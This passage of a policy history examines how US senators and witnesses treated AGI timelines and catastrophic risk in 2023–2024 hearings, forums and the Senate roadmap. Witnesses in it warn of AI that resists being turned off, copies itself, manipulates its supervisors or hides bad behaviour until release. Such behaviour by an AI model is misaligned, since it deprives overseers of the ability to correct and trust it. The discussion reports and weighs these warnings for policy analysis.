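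Russell wanted developers to prove mathematically that their systems were safe, as nuclear engineers must show that a serious accident is extremely unlikely. Until they could, he proposed a mandatory "kill switch" for systems that break into other computers or copy themselves, and forced recalls of systems that do prohibited things, from defaming people to helping terrorists build biological weapons. He hoped the threat of a recall would make companies pay for safety research, since he thought no government agency could match the money going into AGI.

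### What the senators asked in return

Blumenthal had clearly read the statements. He quoted Rutherford's remark, and in his opening speech he described an AI "programmed to resist any turning off". But after calling the time horizon for AI "unimaginably quick", he noted that it included the 2024 election, and his first question was about threats to that election.

Blumenthal returned to advanced AI in the second round. "I think all of you agree we're not decades away", he said of superhuman AI, and put it perhaps a couple of years away. The witnesses had not agreed on this. Russell had given no date, Bengio's range extended to a couple of decades, and Amodei's two to three years applied to people misusing AI in biology. Bengio's "significant probability" gave Blumenthal some basis for the remark, but he presented the early end of one witness's range as the view of all three. He then imagined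 an AI that would "on its own" develop a pandemic virus or decide to poison Washington's water supply, which combined Amodei's concern about biological weapons with Bengio's about loss of control.

He asked whether people could develop countermeasures, and whether a new federal body should do so. Amodei and Bengio both corrected the timeline in their answers. Bengio also estimated that good regulation could make a rogue AI perhaps 100 times less likely, but did not explain how he reached the figure. Later Blumenthal asked whether the law should require "safety brakes", so that people could shut a system down if it started to spread like a virus. Amodei supported this, because some dangerous systems would probably pass their tests.

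Hawley, by contrast, said the "true nightmare" was a world in which one, two or three corporations controlled AI. He asked Amodei about Google's stake in Anthropic, which press reports put at 10 per cent or more, and whether Google might build Claude into its search engine. He also asked about the Kenyan contractors who had screened violent material for OpenAI, some for less than two dollars an hour, and about what a Chinese invasion of Taiwan would do to the supply of chips. The Taiwan question came closest to the subject of timelines. Amodei replied that new American chip factories would take about five to seven years, but that the frightening uses of AI might be two or three years away. Hawley called for faster decoupling from China and did not ask about those uses.

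Klobuchar asked about fake political videos and telephone scams, and Blackburn asked about privacy and musicians' livelihoods. Blackburn also asked Russell whether the industry was mature enough to regulate itself, and he said no. Only Blumenthal asked about superhuman AI or loss of control.

The two leaders' publicity reflected these priorities. *Blumenthal Questions Anthropic CEO & Academic Leaders About Principles for Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, from Senator Richard Blumenthal's office, began its account of his questions with election security. *Hawley, Blumenthal Hold Hearing On Principles For Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2023), from Senator Josh Hawley's office, listed Big Tech's role in smaller AI firms, supply chains and the offshoring of jobs. Even so, the July hearing went considerably further than the one in May. The Press Herald reported that it showed how quickly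 the fear of AI escaping control had moved from science fiction to the mainstream.

### September: "science fiction"

The subcommittee met again on 12 September, the day before the first Insight Forum. It was one of two Senate subcommittee hearings on AI that day (Miller, 2023, *Transcript*). The witnesses were Brad Smith, the president of Microsoft; Woodrow Hartzog, a law professor at Boston University who specialises in privacy and technology; and William Dally, chief scientist and head of research at NVIDIA, whose chips companies use to train AI (*Testimony of Bill Dally*, 2023).

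Dally contradicted the July witnesses. "Uncontrollable general AI is science fiction", he told the senators, according to PYMNTS's *US Senators Admit Tech Oversight Failures, Pledge Stronger Approach With AI*. He argued that AI systems are based on models that people create, that their training and inputs limit what they can do, and that people would therefore always decide how much power to give them.

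Witnesses had used the phrase repeatedly in July because they expected disbelief. Amodei had conceded that the long-term risks "might sound like science fiction", and Bengio had said the same of loss of control before calling it "sound and real computer science". Now a senior scientist from the industry was telling the subcommittee that such risks were indeed science fiction.

Blumenthal followed up by asking Dally how to ensure that fears of uncontrollable, autonomous AI never came true, according to a summary by Tiber Creek Group (2023), a Washington government-relations firm. Dally replied that he had meant only uncontrollable AGI, not autonomous systems in general. He said people should keep AI under control by being involved in every critical application and monitoring what goes into a system to prevent harmful outputs.

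This narrowed the claim considerably, and the advice is in tension with it. If AI stays under control only when people stay involved in every critical application, then control depends on their choosing to do so, and a company in a hurry might not. In Bengio's Auto-GPT example, users had already taken the human out of the loop for convenience. Dally's argument also does not answer Russell's, because people can create a model without knowing what objectives it has learned. Blumenthal's question drew out neither point. He asked Dally how to prevent the danger, but he could have tested the argument better by asking why Bengio and Russell were wrong to think the danger existed.

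Dally did not forecast when AGI might arrive. Someone could agree with what he said and still expect AGI within five years, as long as they also expected people to control it. But he may equally have meant that AGI itself was a fantasy.

NVIDIA stood to gain commercially if senators were not frightened of AI, though Anthropic also stood to gain if they believed that careful laboratories were indispensable. NVIDIA's own account of Dally's testimony emphasised a milder point, that government and industry should balance innovation with responsible deployment. Other senators mostly returned to subjects they had raised before, Klobuchar to fake election material and Ossoff to how a law should define AI.

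### The Blumenthal-Hawley framework

Blumenthal and Hawley had by then published a bipartisan framework for AI legislation. Its main elements were a licensing regime, an independent body to run it, legal liability for AI companies and limits on exports of advanced AI. The framework had no legal force, but the two senators had chosen its contents themselves.

Licensing and oversight respond most directly to the long-term warnings. An agency that can refuse a licence can stop a dangerous system before anybody uses it, which matters most when the harm would be irreversible. Bengio had asked for licences for organisations with access to highly capable systems, and Russell had asked for an agency. In July Blumenthal had also wanted this body to research countermeasures to "autonomous, out-of-control scenarios". But licensing can also serve ordinary purposes. Amodei had described testing as a scaffolding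 in which regulators could begin with tests for misinformation, then add biological weapons and later a system's ability to copy itself. Whether a licence protects against loss of control depends on which of these tests a company must pass to get it.

Liability mainly addresses present harms. PYMNTS reported that the senators wanted Congress to make companies legally liable for the harms of their AI systems. Someone whom a chatbot has defamed, or whose voice a fraudster has cloned, can identify the injury and sue. In June Blumenthal and Hawley had already introduced a bill to deny AI companies the protection of Section 230, the law that shields social media firms from many lawsuits over what their users post. Hawley argued that rights mean nothing if people cannot enforce them in court, and Blumenthal saw private lawsuits as a safeguard in case the industry came to control an agency. The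 threat of damages might also make a company more careful about catastrophic risks, but its effect is limited because a company can't pay more than it owns, and the worst of the events that Bengio described might leave no one alive to bring a lawsuit.

Export limits address the medium-term risks Amodei described. His first recommendation was to secure the supply chain, from the machines that make chips to the trained models on companies' servers, so that hostile states and criminals could not get dangerous systems. Hawley reached a similar position out of concern about China and Taiwan. Such limits might allow time for safety rules at home, as Amodei hoped, but they do not make an American system controllable. They also work only if the supply chain has bottlenecks that can be blocked. Amodei believed it did, particularly in chip production. Dally, whose employer stood to lose sales from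 export limits, told the September hearing that no company or nation controlled a chokepoint for AI development.

Bengio had wanted something more ambitious than export limits. He told Blumenthal in July that the United States needed to agree on safety rules with China as well as work with its allies, because otherwise a rogue actor could build a dangerous system in a country without them. Russell, who had visited Chinese AI institutions the month before, thought Americans slightly overstated the threat from them and described most of their models as inferior copies of American ones.

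As with Altman's licensing proposal, a senator could have supported nearly all of the framework without any view on AGI. Fraud and defamation justify liability, and competition with China justifies export limits. This was probably an advantage for a bipartisan proposal, but it makes the framework less revealing about its sponsors' timelines than Blumenthal's remark about superhuman AI. Congress did not enact the framework, and the two senators tried again with a bill on advanced AI in the next Congress.

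## The Senate's closed forums and the roadmap of May 2024

While Blumenthal and Hawley questioned witnesses in public, four other senators ran their own inquiry, mostly behind closed doors. Chuck Schumer, the New York Democrat who led the Senate majority, worked with Martin Heinrich, a Democrat from New Mexico, and two Republicans, Mike Rounds of South Dakota and Todd Young of Indiana. In their May 2024 report, known as the Senate roadmap, they asked committees to define AGI, estimate how likely it was and draw up a policy for it.

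Schumer had announced the project in June 2023 along with his SAFE Innovation framework, a set of objectives for AI policy. Miller (2023), in *US Senate AI ‘Insight Forum’ Tracker*, recorded that Schumer called this a "moment of revolution" and cited experts who thought the world could be "wholly unrecognizable" in a few years. Schumer used their prediction to justify a departure from Senate routine, saying that the "traditional approach of committee hearings" was not enough and promising a series of Insight Forums. One of the topics he proposed was "guarding against doomsday scenarios".

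### How the working group operated

The Bipartisan Senate AI Working Group began with three briefings for senators in the summer of 2023. The last was the first classified briefing for all senators to deal only with AI, according to the group's roadmap, *Driving U.S. Innovation in Artificial Intelligence* (2024). Nine forums followed, on six days between 13 September and 6 December, with more than 150 experts in all. The first was general, and the others covered innovation, the workforce, high-impact uses such as health care and finance, elections, privacy and liability, transparency and copyright, AI risks, and national security. The group's four senators moderated the forums and invited all their colleagues. They explained that AI did not fall neatly under any single committee, and that they wanted experts to challenge one another candidly.

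The hosts asked each participant for a written statement of up to five pages before the meeting, and published most of them. For the eighth forum, on AI risks, the U.S. Senate's *Statements From The Eighth Bipartisan Senate Forum On Artificial Intelligence* lists statements from 15 of the 17 participants. These show what each person wanted senators to know before the discussion, but not what the senators asked, which arguments they found convincing, or whether a participant conceded a point when challenged. The transcript of the May hearing shows Blumenthal turning a sentence about extinction into a question about jobs. For similar moments at the forums, readers have to rely on what people in the room chose to tell reporters, sometimes anonymously.

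More than 65 senators attended the first forum, but the rules did not let them ask questions. Privacy may have made executives franker, but Elizabeth Warren, a Massachusetts Democrat who was there, said closed-door sessions for technology giants set a "terrible precedent" for making law.

Attendance also fell sharply. Besides the four hosts, Miller's list for the eighth forum has only two senators, Tammy Baldwin and Alex Padilla, and they may not have stayed for all of it. Congressional staff made up more of the audience than usual, so other offices could have received an account of the meeting. But this was the forum where senators were most likely to hear about AGI, and about a tenth as many attended as had attended the one with Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg.

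### The inaugural forum

The guest list for 13 September included the heads of OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Meta and NVIDIA, along with Musk, Bill Gates and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic. Many of the guests probably had inside knowledge of when AGI might arrive, but the main public accounts of the day include no forecast from any of them.

Schumer told reporters afterwards that he had asked whether government needed to play a role in regulating AI, and that everyone had raised a hand (*Majority Leader Schumer Delivers Remarks Outside Of The Inaugural Senate AI Insight*). He said one participant had called for $32 billion for innovation. He mentioned bias, lost jobs and, twice, doomsday scenarios that people had raised in the room, but he did not mention AGI. Miller's list of topics covers election deepfakes, high-risk applications, the workforce, national security and privacy. The summary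 the four senators later published covers similar topics, plus health care.

People who raise doomsday scenarios usually have very capable AI in mind, so somebody at the forums may well have said how soon they expected it. If so, the senators present heard an estimate that the public did not.

### Schumer asks for p(doom)

The eighth forum, on the morning of 6 December, is much better documented. Its full title was "Risk, Alignment, & Guarding Against Doomsday Scenarios". Alignment is the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend. The first hour was for long-term risks and the second for solutions.

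In his prepared remarks, *Senator Schumer Opening Statement*, Senate Majority Leader Schumer (2023) described a push to develop "Artificial General Intelligence, or super-intelligent AI", so powerful that people would see it as a "digital god". He treated AGI and superintelligence as the same thing, but he asked good questions: how many more breakthroughs on the scale of large language models would superintelligent AI require, and would other countries follow if the United States acted "to prevent or slow AGI development"?

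Schumer also asked a question that is not in the prepared text. Axios' *What to know about the last Senate AI forums of this year* (2023) reported, from people in the room, that he opened by asking every participant for their "p(doom)", the probability that AGI would be disastrous for humanity. Miller added that Schumer also asked for a "p(hope)" and allowed thirty seconds or less for the answer. Three participants discussed their answers on the record, and Schumer confirmed to Axios that the subject had come up but declined to give his own number.

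One participant called the moment "kind of surreal" and said the answers varied widely. Malo Bourgon, the chief executive of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that studies how to make smarter-than-human AI safe, gave a double-digit figure but thought there was little point in refining it, because the odds of a coin flip and of Russian roulette were both unacceptable to him. Russell, who had testified in July, rejected the question. He told Miller that doom was not like the weather, because people would decide what happened. Hodan Omaar, an analyst at the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a technology policy think tank, said her figure was in the same range as her figures for other unproven, hypothetical risks.

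Some of the disagreement may have arisen because the question was ambiguous. Suppose somebody thinks there is a 20 per cent chance of AGI this century, and a 50 per cent chance that it would be disastrous if it came. Their p(doom) could be 10 per cent, the chance of disaster this century, or 50 per cent, the chance of disaster given AGI. Neither published account says which Schumer meant, or over what period. The answers also don't show when each person expected AGI, since someone who expects it within five years can put the danger near zero, and someone who expects it in fifty can put the danger very high.

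Russell noticed that several people had answered zero, and that they were almost exactly the people with a financial interest in the matter. He thought their interests were dictating their beliefs. Andrew Ng, who ran an investment firm called the AI Fund, made the opposite accusation in *Written Statement of Andrew Ng*. He wrote that large companies gained from fear because it led to regulation that kept out competitors, that non-profits used it to raise money, and that individuals used it to win attention and speaking fees. Each man had a point, so motives are a poor guide to who was right.

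### What participants wrote about timelines

Bengio, who had also testified in July, defined AGI in *Written Statement of Professor Yoshua Bengio* (Bengio, 2023) as generalist and autonomous systems that match or surpass people "in most or all knowledge work". He wrote that he, Hinton and LeCun all placed it between a few years and a few decades away. In July his upper estimate had been "a couple of decades", though the difference may only be loose wording. He still thought that leading laboratories might build AGI soon.

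To show how fast the field was moving, Bengio pointed out that GPT-2, the most advanced model of 2019, could not reliably count to ten, and that four years later AI systems could write software. He also warned senators that AI could do catastrophic harm before it reached AGI, for instance by designing a deadly virus. He wanted developers of potentially catastrophic systems to show that the systems were safe before fully training them, and regulators to have an off-switch.

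The shortest timeline came from Bourgon (2023), in *Written statement of MIRI CEO Malo Bourgon to the AI Insight Forum*. He began by saying that developers would likely "soon" be able to build AI that surpassed people at most cognitive tasks. Later he was more cautious, calling forecasting notoriously difficult and reporting that a growing number of researchers thought human-level AI increasingly likely within a decade, and possibly within a few years. He did not say how many researchers held this view or how he knew the number was growing.

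Bourgon focused more on what would follow. He argued that progress would not stop at the human level, because once researchers automate a task such as chess, machines generally soon become permanently better at it than people. He expected the same of tasks such as scientific research, persuasion and planning how to gain power. Nobody understood current systems well enough to give them the right goals, and he thought learning how might take generations. If developers built smarter-than-human AI before then, he wrote, the most likely outcome was human extinction. He therefore wanted the United States to lead an international coalition whose members would agree not to build such AI until scientists broadly agreed it was safe.

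Chess supports only part of this, by showing that human ability is not a natural limit. But it has fixed rules and a clear winner, so a program can play itself millions of times and learn from every result. Nobody can rehearse a scientific career or a political campaign that way, and progress on such tasks could be much slower.

As in July, Russell (2023) gave no date of his own for AGI in *Written Statement of Stuart Russell*, but he added some evidence. A team at Microsoft had claimed after months of testing that GPT-4 showed "sparks" of AGI. Ian Hogarth, who chaired the British government's AI taskforce, had counted eight organisations that raised a combined $20 billion in the first three months of 2023 expressly to develop AGI. Russell estimated that this was about ten times the US National Science Foundation's budget for the same period. The funding shows that investors took AGI seriously,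 though they have also put large sums into technologies that never arrived.

Russell was wary of the Microsoft claim. He wrote that such claims were hard to evaluate because people have no experience of a mind that has absorbed thousands of times more text than any human. An answer that looks original may be a blend of existing answers from sources the user has never seen. So neither enthusiasts nor confident sceptics can tell from a chatbot's answers how close it is to general intelligence.

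None of these three men ran a company that was trying to build AGI. Aleksander Madry represented OpenAI at the forum, and Jared Kaplan represented Anthropic.

### The sceptics

Ng could see no plausible path from AI to human extinction, and he did not say when he expected AGI. He illustrated how someone might estimate the extinction risk over the next hundred years by multiplying three probabilities. A leading AI system would have to adopt a goal that involves wiping out humanity (less than 1 in 1,000), the other leading systems would have to fail to notice and stop it (less than 1 in 100), and the first system would have to acquire the means to kill everyone, for instance by manipulating people into using nuclear weapons (less than 1 in 100). The product is less than 1 in 10 million.

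Ng called the calculation hypothetical and his assumptions debatable. The result depends heavily on the second and third numbers, which have to be the chances of those steps given that the earlier ones have already happened. An AI capable of making a serious attempt on humanity would probably also be good at hiding from other systems and manipulating people. If each of those two chances were 1 in 5 instead of 1 in 100, the result would be 1 in 25,000. There are also other routes to catastrophe, such as Bengio's scenario in which organisations gradually hand decisions to AI to keep up with competitors. Still, Ng's method lets readers see exactly where they disagree with him. Bourgon gave no such breakdown for his claim that extinction was the most likely outcome.

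Ng also told the senators that worrying about catastrophe would take some of Congress's limited time for AI away from products that were already risky. He wanted rules for applications, such as medical devices, but not for the underlying technology, which he compared to electric motors. He argued that a law against powerful motors would make little sense, since a small motor can also go into a dangerous machine.

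Omaar (2023) took a middle position. *Risk, Alignment, & Guarding Against Doomsday Scenarios* compared fear of AGI with the earlier fear that the Large Hadron Collider, the particle accelerator near Geneva, would create a black hole and destroy the Earth. The collider turned out to be harmless, but that is little evidence about a different machine, and Omaar did not use the comparison to dismiss the subject. Some experts were warning about AGI and others were dismissing the warnings, and policymakers had no way to know which group was right.

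Omaar proposed an institute modelled on the search for extraterrestrial intelligence. It would agree on a definition of AGI, develop tests for it, watch for signs that somebody had built it, and plan what to do next. Whistleblowers could report to it, and AI companies could take part voluntarily. The proposal did not depend on AGI being imminent, so people with very different timelines could support it. Five months later the four senators also put a definition first, though there is no evidence that they got the idea from her, and they did not propose an institute.

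Accounts of the discussion differ in emphasis. The Washington Examiner's *‘Doomsday’ artificial intelligence* reported a clear divide, with some participants doubting that AGI would arrive in the near term. Miller wrote that many attendees thought AGI would arrive very soon, and that the sharper dispute was over whether it should be the main worry. Okezue Bell, president of the advocacy group Fidutam, told her that several people wanted to start with present problems such as discrimination and disinformation, which might grow into larger ones.

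Schumer told reporters that some participants were less worried about catastrophe than he had expected. In *Senator Schumer Closing Statement*, the forum's published conclusion, Schumer (2023) listed four points on which "we can all agree". One was that alignment research was key to reducing existential risk, and that the federal government had a role in making sure this research happened quickly. Ng saw no plausible path to extinction, so he is unlikely to have agreed that research was the key to avoiding it. The senators later wrote, more accurately, that participants had "varied substantially" in their level of concern.

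### The roadmap's two passages on AGI

The four senators published the 31-page roadmap on 15 May 2024. As a report in the members' own words, it was the third sign of seriousness described earlier. AGI appears in two passages, both in the chapter on national security.

In the first passage, the senators acknowledge the work of the intelligence agencies in monitoring AI developed by adversaries, "including artificial general intelligence (AGI)". They encourage committees to consider legislation to strengthen this work and to make sure that "this long-term monitoring continues". In the second passage, the senators are unsure whether anyone will build AGI, so the first does not mean that an adversary already had it, although it could be read that way. The first passage shows that the senators took AGI seriously enough to want adversaries' work on it monitored, but not how close they thought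 China or anyone else was to building it.

In the second, more substantial passage, the senators recognise a "significant level of uncertainty and unknowns" about whether general-purpose AI systems will achieve AGI, and note that people disagree about what AGI is and when it will officially have arrived. They therefore ask "the relevant committees" to define AGI better with the help of experts, then describe how likely it is and how large its risks would be, and finally develop "an appropriate policy framework based on that analysis".

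This is a sensible approach to an uncertain subject, and it commits the senators to neither side. But the request asks how likely AGI is without giving a period. A committee could answer "almost certain" for the next two centuries and "very unlikely" for the next two years, and only the second answer would help a legislator decide what to do now. The order is also risky because experts have argued about the definition of AGI for years, and if policy has to wait until they agree, it may wait a very long time. Governments often act without an agreed definition. Altman's proposed licensing threshold, for example, was based on particular dangerous capabilities and did not require a definition of AGI.

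The senators had formed the working group because AI did not belong to any one committee, yet they referred AGI, its most uncertain question, back to the relevant committees without naming them. The chapter heading, national security, suggests the committees on armed services and intelligence. But Miller's account lists AGI among the subjects of the eighth forum, on risk, and not of the ninth, on national security, where participants mostly discussed China, procurement and security clearances. By moving AGI from risk to national security, the senators made it look more like a foreign threat and less like something that American companies might lose control of.

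The next item in the same list concerns the use of AI to manage space debris.

### Doomsday, testing and money

In the roadmap's introduction, the senators wrote that they had come together partly because of the "threat of potential doomsday scenarios", which they listed last among the risks, after jobs, existing law and national security. The word "doomsday" next appears in the appendix, in the summary of the eighth forum. The roadmap makes no recommendation about loss of control by name. Schumer had told the forum in December that the government had a role in alignment research, but the roadmap does not mention such research, though its general request for research into the risks of "various AI system capabilities" might cover it.

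The chapter on AI risks is mostly about testing. The senators encouraged companies to test their systems in detail and not to release any that failed to meet industry standards. They asked committees to consider rules based on what a system can do, covering short-, medium- and long-term risks, and to work out when the law should require testing before release. Such rules could apply to AGI and could easily include a test for whether a system can copy itself. But industry would set the standards, at least at first. The senators also did not propose the licensing that Altman had asked for and Blumenthal and Hawley had put in their framework.

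Two other requests come close to AGI without using the term, and they suggest that the senators thought AI could become more than a better search engine. In the workforce chapter, the senators asked for a policy on the long-term future of work as "increasingly capable general purpose AI systems" become able to displace people. A system that displaced people from most jobs would be AGI by OpenAI's definition. In the national security chapter, they asked committees to work out when an AI system would be so dangerous in an adversary's hands that the government should classify it. As a model, they suggested the Energy Department's handling of Restricted Data, the category that covers nuclear weapons secrets.

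The roadmap's requests on funding and AGI were both only encouragement, but the funding request was far more definite. The senators wanted the government to reach at least $32 billion a year for non-defence AI innovation "as soon as possible", a figure from the 2021 commission. According to their summary of the second forum, every participant agreed that federal research spending should at least match the commission's schedule of $8 billion in fiscal year 2024, $16 billion in 2025 and $32 billion from 2026. The roadmap addresses the funding request to the Senate Appropriations Committee by name, suggests emergency funding to close the gap, and lists agencies, programmes and bills. The AGI request has no budget, named recipient or deadline.

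### Innovation first

Most critics of the roadmap attacked it for neglecting present harms. Evan Greer, director of the digital rights group Fight for the Future, said in the group's *Schumer’s new AI framework reads like it was written by Sam Altman* (2024) that it was heavy on "flowery language" about innovation and "pathetic" on discrimination and civil rights. Nicole Gill of Accountable Tech, which campaigns against the power of large technology companies, told FedScoop that it was most concrete about what industry wanted and "merely hand-waving" about many of the most pressing problems (*Government AI funding among priorities in Senate working group roadmap*). *The Road to Regulating AI* (Frazier, 2024) reported that critics found it "woefully light on details" after so much work. The head of IBM supported the roadmap, as did TechNet, an association of technology executives, which praised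 the funding for research and for the government's new AI Safety Institute.

Gill's comparison is fair, as the difference between the requests on money and on AGI shows. Greer's headline about Altman is less fair, because Altman's main request to Congress had been a licensing agency, and the senators left it out. OpenAI may have been happier with public money and no licences, but in that case the roadmap was better for the company than what its chief executive had requested.

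The critics paid little attention to the AGI passages. Frazier gave them a few lines and had to take a definition of AGI from elsewhere because the senators had not supplied one. *US Senate AI Working Group Releases Policy Roadmap* (Miller, Lennett and Hendrix, 2024) sorted the recommendations into funding, new legislation and further study, and put the AGI request in the last group.

Schumer had called innovation his "North Star", but had added that AI would fall short of its potential if it came at the cost of civil rights or economic security. He answered the charge that the roadmap lacked substance by saying that the working group had never meant to replace the committees. "It's going to be done by the committees", he said of any legislation, and he hoped they would produce bipartisan bills that the Senate could pass before the end of the year.

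Rounds had given this reason before the criticism. In December he told reporters that the group had "five or six" bills in mind but would not name them, because committees would be less willing to work on proposals that others had already claimed. A bill normally needs a committee's support to advance, so the tactic made sense. But it fits poorly with Schumer's argument in June 2023 that committee hearings were not enough for so urgent a subject. Eleven months later, the group returned the subject to the committees with a list of suggestions.

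The four had also introduced a bill of their own, the Artificial Intelligence Advancement Act of 2023, on the day they announced the second forum. By Miller's account, it provided for rewards for people who find flaws in AI systems, and for reports on data sharing, financial regulation and military uses of AI. They could easily have added a report on the definition and likelihood of AGI, since an agency could have written one without any new power. In the roadmap they endorsed the bill's section on finance, but on AGI they only made a request to colleagues.

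It is unclear whether any committee carried out the AGI request before the 118th Congress ended in January 2025. The senators had not asked anyone to report back, so there is no single place to look for an answer. A hearing on AGI forecasts would have met only a small part of the request. To meet all of it, a committee would have had to define AGI, publish its own estimate of the likelihood and the risks, and base a policy on them.

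## September 2024: former laboratory insiders testify

On 17 September 2024, four months after the Senate roadmap asked unnamed committees to look into AGI, Blumenthal and Hawley's subcommittee held a hearing at which two witnesses focused mainly on AGI. It was the subcommittee's sixth hearing on AI in that Congress, according to the Office of Senator Richard Blumenthal's *Blumenthal and Hawley to Hold Hearing on Artificial Intelligence Regulation*. The four witnesses listed in the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of AI* (2024) had all worked at a large technology company or helped to govern one.

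Four former insiders testified under oath. Helen Toner, of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, had sat on OpenAI's nonprofit board from 2021 until November 2023. William Saunders had spent three years at OpenAI studying how people could understand and control AI systems before resigning in February 2024. Margaret Mitchell had started Google's Ethical AI team and now worked at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. David Evan Harris had worked on election interference and responsible AI at Facebook and its parent company, Meta.

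### Toner's case for acting before experts agree

In *Written testimony of Helen Toner*, Toner (2024) argued that AI companies and policymakers were further apart on AGI than on any other subject. She named OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta, Amazon, Microsoft and xAI as companies explicitly trying to build it. People in policy circles tended to see this goal as science fiction or "a marketing ploy", but the companies' own scientists and engineers were entirely serious about it. Many of them thought AGI was achievable within 10 or 20 years, and some thought it could take as little as 1 to 3 years.

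These ranges are Toner's report of what other people believed. They didn't come from a survey, and she didn't say how many people held each view. She gave no date of her own and told the senators she did not know how long they had to prepare for smarter-than-human AI. She asked them to accept only that human-level AI in the next decade or two was a "real possibility", serious enough to prepare for now.

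The roadmap had called for experts to define AGI before Congress made policy for it. Toner thought that arguments over the definition often derailed the discussion and that legislators didn't need a perfect one. In her view, they needed to know only that companies were spending billions of dollars to build machines that could do a growing share of human tasks, and that the effort seemed to be working. ChatGPT's makers saw it as one step in work they had been doing for years, though it may have looked like a sudden leap to the public.

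Many of the people who expected to build AGI also thought it could be disastrous. Toner quoted Amodei's estimate of a 10 to 25 per cent chance that something would go catastrophically wrong "on the scale of human civilization". Researchers had no agreed way to measure how fast AI was approaching AGI or what risks a given model posed, and she called the existing safety methods "bandaids". Companies were also under pressure to beat their competitors and attract investors. Some set a launch date and did only the safety work that time allowed, when they should have delayed the launch until they met a safety standard.

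Toner agreed with AI companies that the science was young, but she rejected their frequent claim that this made it too early to regulate. The companies were building and selling their systems without waiting for the science to mature, so a government that waited would leave every decision to them. This is a good answer to anyone who wants no rules, but a weaker one to someone who worries about particular rules, since a law passed too early might require the wrong test and be hard to repeal.

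Toner tried to avoid this problem by choosing measures that would be useful whether AGI came soon or not. She wanted Congress to require transparency from developers of high-stakes systems, fund research on measuring AI and making it safe, support independent auditors, protect whistleblowers, hire more technical experts and clarify who is liable for harm. She also wanted Congress to prepare stronger oversight that it could introduce later, "perhaps quickly, perhaps slowly". The AI of 2024 already justified the first six measures, but they would be a modest response if the most alarming forecasts were right. Her argument about AGI therefore matters most to the case for preparing stronger oversight.

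When Hawley asked whether OpenAI was doing enough to protect the public, Toner said it depended "entirely on how rapidly their research progresses". She said she had serious concerns if the company's most aggressive predictions were correct, but was somewhat less worried if they were wrong.

### Saunders and the three-year claim

Saunders used OpenAI's work-based definition of AGI and said that somebody could plausibly build it in as little as three years. He based this partly on o1, which OpenAI had announced a few days earlier. In high school, Saunders had spent years training for an international computer science competition. OpenAI's systems had gone from failing to qualify for it to winning a gold medal, doing better than he had.

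This was striking evidence of rapid progress in a skill relevant to his own job. But competition problems are well defined, and a computer can check the solutions. Most jobs are not like that, and his definition of AGI required systems that could work by themselves for long periods. He didn't tell the subcommittee under what conditions the system had won its medal. He acknowledged "significant gaps" between existing systems and AGI but didn't list them or explain why three years might be enough to close them.

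Saunders also said o1 was the first system to show steps towards biological weapons risk, because it could help experts plan how to reproduce a known biological threat. That ability fell well short of Amodei's July 2023 forecast, since o1 helped only people who were already experts.

In the last minutes of the hearing, according to Tech Policy Press's transcript, Saunders said he had put the chance of "something that could be catastrophically dangerous" within about three years (by about September 2027) at 10 per cent or more. He added that it would probably take longer, perhaps five or ten years. So when he called the three-year timeline "plausible", he seems to have meant a chance of perhaps one in ten. The two statements are about slightly different events, though, since an AI could be catastrophically dangerous without being able to do most jobs.

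Saunders said that, for long periods, weaknesses in OpenAI's systems would have allowed him or hundreds of other engineers to bypass access controls and steal the company's most advanced models, including GPT-4. If a foreign government stole a model, American safety rules would no longer cover the stolen copy. He feared that two countries might end up in a standoff, each afraid of how the other would use the same system.

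Saunders left OpenAI because he had lost faith in AI companies to make responsible decisions about AGI by themselves. Developers train AI partly by having human supervisors reward it when it appears to be doing the right thing. Saunders warned that a more capable system might find ways to manipulate its supervisors, or hide bad behaviour until after its release. He had been on the "Superalignment" team, which OpenAI set up to solve this problem. By his account, its leaders and many of its researchers resigned after struggling to get the resources they needed, and the team no longer existed.

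### Mitchell and Harris on other priorities

Mitchell doubted that AGI was a sensible goal. She told the subcommittee that she did not know what it would mean for an AI system to have human-level intelligence. She could understand the idea of a system that did well on many tasks that matter to people, but thought it was a mistake to group those tasks and call the result human-like. She thought developers should decide which tasks they want done and build a system for each, because they could then test it properly and keep it within its domain.

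Mitchell (2024) gave a technical reason for this in *Written Testimony*, where she called "general purpose" a myth. She argued that a model learns whatever tasks happen to be represented in its training data, and that calling it "general" means only that nobody has specified them. In 2015 she had shown one of her own systems a series of photographs of a huge explosion at an oil depot, which had injured dozens of people. It generated a comment about how great the scene was, because its training data was biased towards cheerful remarks.

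Mitchell therefore argued that people worried about present harms and people worried about extinction needed much the same solution. If developers knew how particular data led to particular behaviour, they could predict both discrimination and an AI that activates weapons while lying about it. She compared existing practice to baking without a recipe. But she acknowledged that researchers disagree about whether a model can do things with no counterpart in its training data. Saunders worried about systems that find "novel ways" to manipulate their supervisors. If a model can learn deception from the rewards it receives, developers could miss the danger even with a perfect inventory of its data.

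Harris worked on deepfakes, elections, bias and harm to children. He thought voluntary commitments did not work, since a company that behaves responsibly can lose customers to one that doesn't. He was openly uncertain about AGI. Russell, his colleague at Berkeley, had invited him to conferences full of computer scientists trying to stop AI from "eliminating our species", and as a sociologist he had found it hard to decide whether they were right. But when the discussion turned to policy, he found almost no disagreement. Everyone wanted liability, licensing and registration, and many also wanted provenance, meaning ways to tell whether a person or an AI made something.

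The agreement is real, but it may not last once lawmakers start drafting a law, because a licensing agency with a small budget might have to choose between testing for bias and testing for loss of control. Provenance labels, which help a voter who sees a fake video, would not help anyone regain control of an AI system.

### How much insiders can know

Insiders are most useful when they describe what they have seen. Saunders was in a good position to know whether he could have stolen GPT-4, and OpenAI could have disputed the claim if it were false. He also described the agreement OpenAI gave departing employees, who would lose all their equity in the company unless they promised not to criticise it or reveal that they had signed. Toner described a joint safety board that was supposed to approve OpenAI products before Microsoft used them. Early in the board's existence, Microsoft released GPT-4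 to tens of thousands of users in India without its approval. (The press had already reported this, which was why she felt able to discuss it.)

Former insiders also know what their colleagues say in private. An executive who says AGI is close may be trying to raise money, but Saunders had given up his job, and he said that many people inside OpenAI talked about odds similar to his. Toner said that outsiders dismissed AGI as a marketing ploy. Saunders's testimony makes that hard to do, because it shows that the belief that AGI could be close was sincere, even if it could still be wrong.

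The witnesses' inside access was less useful for forecasting than the hearing's title, "Insiders' Perspectives", might suggest. Toner had left OpenAI's board ten months earlier, and Saunders had left the company seven months earlier. Saunders's main evidence of rapid progress was a system OpenAI had already announced publicly. He may have seen unreleased work that supported his forecast, but he described none for the senators to judge.

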